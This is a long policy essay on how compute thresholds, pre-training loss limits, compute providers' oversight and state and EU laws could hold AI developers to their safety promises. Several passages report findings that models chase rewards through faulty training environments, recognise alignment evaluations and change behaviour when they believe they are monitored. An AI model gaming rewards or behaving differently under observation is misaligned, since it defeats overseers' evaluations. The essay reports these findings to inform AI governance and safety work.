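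Kaplan attributed the efficiency to algorithmic progress. The fullest account of his argument, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports his view that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run passing 10^26, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. Compute would remain perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it, but the amount used in one run no longer gives a good idea of what the model can do.

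This seriously weakens the case for using 10^26 FLOPs as a trigger. Suppose a provider had rented out chips in January 2026 on the condition that the developer promised to have an outsider test any model above that threshold. The developer could have kept its promise and still released several leading models untested. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the threshold alone would miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has urged regulators to use 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

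A lower threshold would cover more models, but it would become outdated in the same way. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing rules on the assumption that bigger pre-training runs produce more advanced AI, while developers were turning to other methods, such as having models reason at length before they answer. He thought progress in pre-training might be stalling. Pre-training is now improving quickly again, but he was right about the weakness in the rules.

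### A limit on pre-training loss

If algorithms have loosened the link between computing and ability, one remedy is to measure what the computing achieved. Pre-training loss does this for the first stage of training. A tester gives the model text that it has not seen and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

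L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where n is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability given to token xᵢ after the model has read the ones before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that managed only a quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Perplexity expresses the same thing as e^L, which is 2 for the first model and 4 for the second. Lower is better.

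On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity as a shared measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as drawing mostly on one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, so progress on that process should reveal a good deal about progress overall. Pachocki published OpenAI's own loss figures, though they help competitors see where the company stands. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, and stay within each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

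This is an if-then commitment with two triggers, one that stops the developer and one that lets it continue. The first is a numerical limit on loss. Loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, so a developer can forecast before a run whether the model will cross the limit, and measure the result before reinforcement learning begins. The second trigger is much less definite because the proposal doesn't specify the milestone.

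Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts much of the case for using loss, calling it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Loss also reflects a wide range of abilities in a single number, does not reach a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do, and can give warning of abilities nobody has yet thought to test. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which falls from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2.

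Those numbers can't be compared with OpenAI's, which are around 0.9 for models from 2024 and 2025, because the two companies measure loss on different text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores also vary with how a developer divides text into tokens and how it trains its models. Developers would therefore need to use the same test if they were to share a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily.

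### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
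| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive Claude Sonnet models each had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If so, a developer bound by a loss limit over that period could have gone from chatbots to reasoning models without getting much closer to the limit.

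More recently the mismatch has reversed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Capability scores have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. The scores are imperfect because Anthropic tested different models in different configurations, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between GPT-4o and o3.

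The second objection is that developers can make loss look worse without making the finished model any weaker. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so a worse figure does a developer almost no commercial harm. To get a worse score on a broad capability index, the developer has to either sell a poorer product or lie about how good it is, and an auditor has a better chance of catching that lie. Larsen and colleagues agree that developers could game the loss measure, and add that it may be hard to define gaming because a company might have honest reasons to change its training objective. They propose that competent auditors read the training code and data. A loss limit would then depend on giving outsiders access to some of a developer's most closely guarded material.

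Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns its rewards, and from a flaw in even one, the model can learn to chase scores at the expense of what its developers wanted. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan linked some recent incidents to faulty environments. He also compared four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. In automated audits, where a higher score means worse behaviour, the smallest model scored 3.19, and the other three, built on progressively stronger pre-trained models, scored 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67.

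Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is thin. It covers four models from one company, and the model that scored best was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. There is also a risk that monitors will have less reasoning to read, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. I think the first two objections are stronger than the third.

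Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would adopt the limit anyway. In their view, the gap around reinforcement learning is a reason to add further limits, and developers could amend the standard as abuses came to light. They worry more that a developer could keep improving its algorithms while holding back from large runs, then catch up very quickly once the limit lifts or it decides to break its promise. In the earlier inequality, the gain from breaking the promise would grow for as long as the developer kept it. They would therefore limit progress on pre-training algorithms as well.

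Kaplan's counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds three other measurements:

- the model's overall capability after all its training;
- its ability to escape monitoring;
- how far AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people.

Embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's would test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting them. The developer would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. The drawback of Kaplan's broader set is timing, because nobody can measure a model's final capability until the developer has paid for the whole training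 run.

### Tests that are hard to settle

Capability tests come closest to what people worry about, but they are becoming harder to use. METR made this the headline finding of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers the abilities that matter for automating AI research. METR rates models on tasks that people have also completed, and scores each task's difficulty by how long the people took. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. These estimates are easier to dispute than recorded times.

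Open-ended work also needs a judge. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A developer could more easily dispute a verdict on a research plan than a computer's check of whether a program runs.

Anthropic's policy contains a trigger of this kind, which it calls dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating that research. In early November, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic,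 concluded from the public version of that study that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Outsiders could not settle the matter from the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. So even with a numerical trigger ("twice as fast"), a company and an informed outsider still disagreed about whether it had been met.

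Models may also recognise a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure comes from tests of the model's behaviour, not its capabilities, and does not show that the model acted on that possibility. But 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour according to whether anyone is monitoring them. A good result may therefore show only how a model behaves when it suspects it is being monitored.

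The example promise avoids part of this problem. Its test clause requires a test but no particular result, so a dispute over the score would not release the developer from its duty. A commitment to withhold a model that fails the test would have the full problem.

### Waiting for a fixed time

A promise tied to a fixed period is harder to dispute. The waiting clause lasts 60 days regardless of what the model can do or how algorithms improve. The start date is less clear, because developers save working copies of a model throughout training, and reinforcement learning can continue after staff have begun using one of them. Unless the promise specifies which copy counts as the finished model, the developer can choose when the 60 days begin.

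According to 机器之心, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and focus on protecting weights and on alignment research. An outsider can check such a delay only against an earlier start date, such as the one on Belfield's list of disclosures.

A fixed waiting period also doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. Sixty days may be far too long for a minor update and too short for evaluators to assess a model that does something new. As AI speeds up research, a developer gives up more progress by waiting and is more tempted to start early, while evaluators still get only 60 days.

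Anthropic's first policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months if that came sooner. Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms, which fixes the main flaw of a plain FLOP count. However, making the adjustment requires inside knowledge of those algorithms, so a provider would have to trust the developer's calculation.

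### Keeping the letter of a promise

A promise tied to an outdated trigger can fail without anyone cheating, as one tied to 10^26 FLOP would have in 2026. Vague terms give a developer more opportunity to evade its promise. Pachocki's proposal requires someone to declare that understanding and monitoring have reached the milestone, but Larsen and colleagues point out that he doesn't say who would decide. If the developer decides, it could meet the condition by calling its existing monitoring good enough.

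A promise about a model needs to define when further training makes it a new model. Otherwise, it is unclear whether last year's test still counts after a great deal more training. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as new if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and as a derivative of the old model below that.

"Release" is now the most important of these words. Kaplan's figures include a November 2026 model, the most capable that Anthropic uses internally, with a loss of 0.225 and a capability score of 186.3. Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale, scores 179.4. A promise to test models before release would not yet apply to the internal model, although Anthropic's staff could already be using it to build the next one. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also notes that risks now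 emerge earlier, during development. The example promise covers this case because its test clause applies before the developer's own staff use the model.

The journal article on compute thresholds recommends updating the trigger, which would keep it closer to its purpose. But a developer that is allowed to update its own trigger can also loosen it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. A provider that wants a trigger to stay current therefore needs the right to refuse changes.

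## What can a compute provider see, require and refuse?

The right to refuse changes is of little use to a provider that can't tell when a customer has broken its promise, or can't afford to act when it does. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what providers could do on a government's behalf. They compare them with banks, which have to identify their customers and help stop illicit payments, and with airlines, which check passengers' identities and sometimes deny them boarding. They give compute providers four roles:

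- securing systems, which means protecting weights, training data and algorithms from thieves;
- keeping records of who used the chips and how much;
- verifying customers' identities and checking that their activities match what they have declared;
- enforcing rules by limiting or ending a customer's access.

Compute providers already keep detailed records to bill customers accurately, and they can close a customer's account whenever they need to. The provider usually secures the buildings, hardware and network, while the customer is responsible for its own staff, data and passwords. Heim and colleagues think that a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not hackers working for a state.

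Verification is a compute provider's hardest role, because the information it most wants is often in the part of the system it has agreed not to look at.

### What the provider's own records show

Heim and colleagues sorted the information by how close it comes to the customer's secrets:

| Information | Does the provider already collect it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is |
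| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | The kind of work, and how much of it |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | The same, more precisely |
| Code, data and training settings | No | What the customer trained or tested |

A provider can rule out most customers from billing records alone, because very few rent tens of thousands of AI chips connected by a fast network. Those that do are probably planning a large training run. During pre-training, the chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate, the machines exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic passes between the cluster and the internet. In six interviews, commercial providers said they often already collect data like this to improve their services.

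Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy, using data from a collection of more than 3,000 workloads. A provider would face a harder problem. Researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves on a few types of hardware, and the classifiers had to identify a workload's design, not whether it was training or inference (the everyday running of a finished model).

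Even a classifier that is right 95% of the time may not be accurate enough. Suppose a provider handles 200 large workloads in a year, ten of them frontier training runs, and its classifier is 95% accurate on both kinds. It would correctly flag nine or ten of the frontier runs, but also flag nine or ten of the other 190 workloads. About half of its warnings would be false, and each false warning could lead the provider to report an innocent customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are running and following up when the readings don't match. They also warn that a determined customer might be able to disguise its work, and that providers still need methods that hold up against this.

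They judged in 2024 that providers could probably recognise large pre-training runs and large-scale inference. Reinforcement learning may be harder to classify because it also involves inference, which the model does when it attempts practice tasks.

A compute provider can measure how much computing a customer does more easily than it can identify the purpose. It can calculate an upper limit by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the time the customer had them. The hypothetical run in the previous section used 20,000 chips, each capable of up to 10^15 operations a second, for 87 days, so the limit is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Billing records alone would therefore not establish whether the run had passed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Readings from the chips would show that they were busy only 40% of the time and performed about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

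Even that total is only an upper limit on what the provider supplied for any single model. The customer may have trained one large model or several small ones, and it may have done further work with another provider.

None of this requires the provider to read the customer's code or data, although Heim and colleagues accept that detailed readings could reveal something about them. Without access to either, a provider cannot currently tell which model a customer is running, what data went into it or whether anyone ran a particular safety test. Signed reports from the chips might eventually let a customer prove such things without revealing the rest.

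### Knowing the customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out enough computing power to train a frontier model should have to identify their customers, as banks do. US providers had no such obligation at the time, though Microsoft had suggested a similar one.

Under the proposal, the government and the industry would agree on a threshold in total operations, which providers can work out from the chip-hours they bill. Providers would check identities, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would build up the staff to run the scheme, and the United States would press other countries to adopt compatible rules. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over export controls because a provider can reduce or cut off remote access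 at any time, while nobody can take back an exported chip.

They also hoped that the scheme would help the government check whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments, but it would help only a little. The government could learn from a provider's records that a company has trained a large model, and so know whom to ask, but not whether the company red-teamed it. Much the same is true of most of the promises companies made to the White House in 2023.

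In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, proposed a narrower rule that covered only foreign customers, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), US providers and their resellers would have had to identify these customers and their ultimate owners. When a foreign customer planned to train a large model, the provider would have had to report the expected computing use, the start and end dates, and some information about the model and the customer's cybersecurity practices. The government could have ordered a provider to close an account or refuse to open one.

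That list overlaps with Belfield's and also depends on the developer's honesty. Allison and Triolo pointed out that providers can see heavy use of their chips but would probably have to rely on customers' own accounts of their safety testing and past security breaches. They also expected resistance from abroad. A group of French experts had warned President Emmanuel Macron that the plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance, and other governments had reason to dislike a US power to cut off their companies.

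The Department of Commerce intended to finish the rule, also known as the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, by the end of 2024. It was still a proposal in March 2025, and the department appears to have neither issued a final version nor formally withdrawn it since. By then President Trump had revoked the Biden order behind the rule's section on training runs. The identity checks are based on an order Trump signed in January 2021.

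Know-your-customer checks have returned as a way to keep chips from China. Licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require companies that receive certain advanced chips to screen remote users rigorously and keep out unauthorised ones. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access itself. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the department had not treated cloud computing as an export. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

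Without waiting for it, the department issued a rule, in force since November 19, that controls the chips instead of the service. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue doing so.

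The US government now has considerable control over who may rent advanced chips, but that control depends on where the customer comes from. An American developer could break every clause of the example promise without being subject to the November rule.

### Access on conditions

A contract could cover what these rules leave out. Providers already enforce terms of service, and Heim and colleagues suggest adding terms about how customers develop and use AI. Before a run, a provider could withhold its chips until the developer proves it has taken a required step, such as notifying the government. During the run, the provider could check the developer's declarations against its own readings. Before a model goes on the market, the provider could ask for evidence of any approval the law requires.

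If the developer breaks the terms, the provider can stop the workload, reduce the number of chips, impose a fine, or close the account and report the customer to the authorities. Suspending a run delays the developer, but the developer can usually resume from a saved copy. Closing the account is more disruptive, though a developer that has kept its copies may be able to continue with another provider. Reporting costs the provider less income, but it achieves little unless the authorities have the power to act. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found no explicit US authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later, and the powers they examined didn't cover domestic developers.

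Refusing service is expensive. The hypothetical run takes about 42 million chip-hours. At an invented price of $2 an hour, a provider that turned it away would give up about $84 million, and one that stopped it halfway would give up $42 million, unless it could rent the chips to someone else. A provider's threat to refuse service is therefore most credible when chips are scarce, because the provider could find another customer quickly and the developer would struggle to find other chips.

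A threat to refuse service is least credible when the provider has built a data centre for a single customer. The provider is then in much the same position as Fisher Body, because the customer knows that the capacity is worth far less to anyone else.

### The clause about artificial general intelligence

The best-known agreement between a developer and its compute provider, OpenAI's with Microsoft, once contained a trigger based on what OpenAI's models could do. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows that clause through seven years of announcements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it technologies that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). For years afterwards, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

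OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition was too vague for a contract worth billions. According to a December 2024 news report, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, around $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

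The panel had a sensible purpose. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it, so neither could be trusted to decide. But the arrangement lasted about six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a summary of new terms that does not mention a panel:

- Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products appear first on its cloud service, Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.
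- OpenAI can serve its products to customers through any cloud provider.
- Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer an exclusive one.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.
- Microsoft remains a major shareholder.

The payments are to continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both take this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, though neither company has said so explicitly.

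The clause decided who would own and earn what. It was not a safety commitment, because reaching AGI would not have obliged OpenAI to test a model, withhold it or stop training. Its history is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to write a promise into a compute contract. The two companies spent years trying to define the trigger, found an outside judge, and then dropped the arrangement when it no longer suited them. Schelling's point about waivers applies, since nobody outside the contract had a right to object.

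No public contract appears to make access to training chips depend on promises about a model's testing or release. Developers and providers keep many of their terms confidential, so a private contract may include such a condition, but regulators and the public can't rely on terms they have never seen.

### Providers with an interest in the outcome

Microsoft's position also shows how hard it would be for a provider to enforce commitments impartially. If Microsoft cut off OpenAI over a broken promise, it would lose rental income, some of its share of OpenAI's revenue and part of the value of its stake. Delaying a model could also delay Microsoft's own products, because it has a licence to use OpenAI's models in them.

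Microsoft also competes with OpenAI. Dellinger (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*, reports that Microsoft has set out to reach superintelligence on its own. A competitor might be too quick to find a breach, which is the hazard Williamson saw in hostages whose holder would profit from keeping them. A developer would also hesitate to tell a rival its training dates and expected capabilities. A provider that is both investor and rival has reasons to overlook a breach and reasons to invent one, and these don't cancel out because neither depends on whether the developer kept its word.

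Heim and colleagues see similar problems in other partnerships, such as Anthropic's financial ties with Amazon. They warn that linked companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress. They recommend more outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. In the longer term they would consider licensing providers, requiring them to be sufficiently independent of their customers, and using competition law to limit the closest partnerships.

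Some developers have no separate provider to hold them to a commitment. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Meta uses most of its computing itself. A promise to its own cloud division would not bind a company, because the same management could release it from the promise. Heim and colleagues would therefore apply the same duties to internal computing, so that a company couldn't escape them by claiming to have no customer. A government would have to impose those duties and inspect the records. Contracts alone would bind only developers that rent computing, which would give the others an advantage.

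Developers that rent compute can also switch providers. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had cloud deals with Amazon and Google when it changed its terms with Microsoft. A provider that insists on strict conditions may lose the customer to one that doesn't, much as Anthropic feared losing ground if it paused alone. Heim and colleagues see the same danger between countries and conclude that an oversight scheme would need broad international support to last.

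### The example promise on rented chips

Suppose an independent provider agrees to write the example promise into its contract. It could not confirm the test clause from its own data, because a safety test looks like any other use of the model. It could ask the named evaluator for written confirmation, but would then be relying on the evaluator. If the developer began serving customers on a large scale before the confirmation arrived, the provider's data might reveal a breach, but the data would show only a lot of inference, not which model was running. A few hundred employees using an untested model would be much harder to notice.

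The waiting clause is even harder to check. The provider could probably see if the developer started another large pre-training run on its chips within the 60 days, but that would be a breach only if the new model had helped to prepare the run. That help might be writing code or choosing data, which look like ordinary inference. A developer might also break the clause without starting any large run within the 60 days. Anthropic's promise to delay its next pre-training run would be easier to check, because it concerns the kind of work providers recognise best. But Anthropic uses both Amazon's and Google's clouds, so neither company could confirm it alone.

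A provider would learn of a breach of the weights clause at the same time as everyone else. It measures how much data leaves its cluster but normally can't inspect the contents, and a developer has many legitimate reasons to move its own weights. The model from the hypothetical run, with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, would take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once the developer has a copy elsewhere, the provider can only refuse to rent the developer chips for its next model or sue for breach of contract.

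## When does the law hold a developer to its own promise?

To sue for breach of contract, a provider needs a contract that contains the developer's promise. American courts generally enforce a promise made in exchange for something from the other party. A clause in the chip rental agreement would qualify, but a statement on the developer's website usually would not. A court can make an exception for someone who reasonably relied on such a statement, but it is hard to claim reasonable reliance on a safety policy that the company has said it will keep revising.

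Even with a contract, the provider may recover very little. Damages compensate the injured party for its loss, and a provider that received its full rent loses almost nothing when the developer skips a safety test. The two can agree on damages in advance, but courts won't enforce a sum that is far out of proportion to the likely loss, because they regard it as a penalty. The sum needed to deter a breach depends on the developer's gain, which may be much larger than the provider's loss. A court order forbidding publication would be more useful than damages for the weights clause, if the provider learned of the plan in time to seek it.

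### Promises to customers and investors

Consumer-protection law can apply to a promise that was not part of a bargain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2012 it settled a case against Facebook, which had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. Facebook accepted an order but paid no fine. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

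Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, promised not to rent out customers' personal information. It later changed its policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. In 2004 the FTC charged that this was unfair, and Gateway settled. In the FTC's view, a company could change its terms for the future, but not for people who had already handed something over under the earlier terms. A cloud company that has supplied chips because of a developer's earlier safety policy is in a similar position to Gateway's customers. However, it is not a typical consumer, and no regulator appears to have extended the argument to AI safety policies.

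Ordinary customers would struggle to show that a missed safety test affected what they bought. They can more easily complain about the product itself. A lawsuit against Anthropic, for example, alleges that the company's weekly usage limits conflict with its marketing (Çıtak, 2026, *Anthropic sued over alleged misleading Claude Max usage caps*).

Companies that sell shares to the public also have a duty not to mislead investors about anything material. If the registration document for a share sale contains a materially false statement, the company is liable even if it made an honest mistake. Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission can sue, and investors' losses can run to billions of dollars.

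Statements about the past are easier to challenge than promises. "We tested the model before our staff used it" is true or false when the company publishes it, but "we will test the model" is misleading only if the company didn't mean it or had no reasonable basis for it. Courts also tend to dismiss vague assurances as promotional talk. A company can also protect itself by warning investors, as Anthropic did in November when it said it might soon meet its threshold for AI research. Securities law protects only investors, who may profit from a broken safety promise until something goes wrong.

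### Laws that make a developer follow its framework

Three American states require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came first, and New York and Illinois followed it closely. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, third-party assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The law lets the developer choose most of these approaches.

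The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, which includes writing a framework. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same duties.

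| | Who is covered | Duties that can apply before training ends | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP; most duties require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; send summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
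| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file a disclosure statement before developing a model | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | Same as New York | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
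| EU AI Act and code | Models on the EU market, presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold; under the code, write a framework and evaluate the model during development | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

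The state laws apply to a developer from the start of a training run, because their definitions include anyone who has "initiated the training" of a model and intends to use enough computing power. It is less clear when the model is covered. The laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, which a partly trained model may not have used yet. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws apply to any developer, wherever it is based, whose models are accessible to users in those states.

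New York and Illinois also require a filing before development. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It does not describe the planned run, so it contains none of the eight items on Belfield's list. A developer that fails to file can be charged $1,000 a day.

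The threshold leaves a larger gap, because a framework has to cover only models above 10^26 FLOP. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train. A developer subject to the laws because of one larger model could therefore leave its smaller ones out of its framework. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by rule. Under the final law, the department only makes recommendations, and any change requires the legislature to act.

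### Changing the framework during a run

All three state laws allow a developer to revise its framework after training begins. The developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give notice beforehand or get anyone's consent. None of the laws keeps the old version in force for a training run already under way.

Suppose a developer starts the hypothetical 87-day run on March 1, with the test clause in its framework, and removes the clause on May 1. The run ends on May 27, and staff begin using the untested model that day. Read literally, the law gives the developer until May 31 to publish the change, so a provider could learn that the promise had been withdrawn four days after the developer did what the promise had ruled out. The Attorney General might argue that the old published version still applied or that leaving it online was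 misleading, but the laws don't settle either question.

The laws do prevent a developer from excusing an earlier breach by changing its framework later. If staff had used the model on April 20, while the test clause was in force, the revision on May 1 would not undo the violation. The framework must also describe what would lead the developer to update it, and the duty to comply covers that description too. But the developer can revise the description like any other part of the framework.

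A provider also needs to know which document the law enforces. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may never become part of the framework the state enforces.

Signatories to the European code may update their frameworks too, but they must log the changes and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The Act's duties to evaluate a model and reduce serious risks continue whatever the framework says. If an evaluation has raised serious concerns and the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Act also allows the Commission to make that commitment binding, and the developer can't then withdraw it alone. None of the state laws has an equivalent, but the procedure deals with a risk that has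 already appeared and was not designed to secure promises before training. A model that a developer uses only internally may also fall outside the Act, which mainly regulates models placed on the EU market.

There is a reasonable case for letting developers revise their frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A framework frozen for months could require a test that researchers had since found useless. But the state laws treat replacing a bad test the same as abandoning testing. The developer has to explain either change, and no official has to accept the explanation.

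SB 53 would therefore protect the example promise only temporarily. The law requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators and how it reviews risks before extensive internal use, but it does not require an evaluator to test every model first. It also requires a description of how the developer secures unreleased weights, but it does not forbid publishing them, and it has no waiting period. If a developer wrote all three clauses into its framework, the state could fine it for ignoring them, but only until the developer removed them.

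### What a million dollars buys

Benjamin Todd, a writer who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. That is about $190,000 a minute. At that rate, the two companies together take in California's maximum fine of $1 million in a little over five minutes, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois can seek for a repeated violation in about 16 minutes.

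Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators cut the Act's maximum fines by nine tenths, which brought the law closer to California's. Before the change, a developer could have owed $10 million for its first violation and $30 million for a later one.

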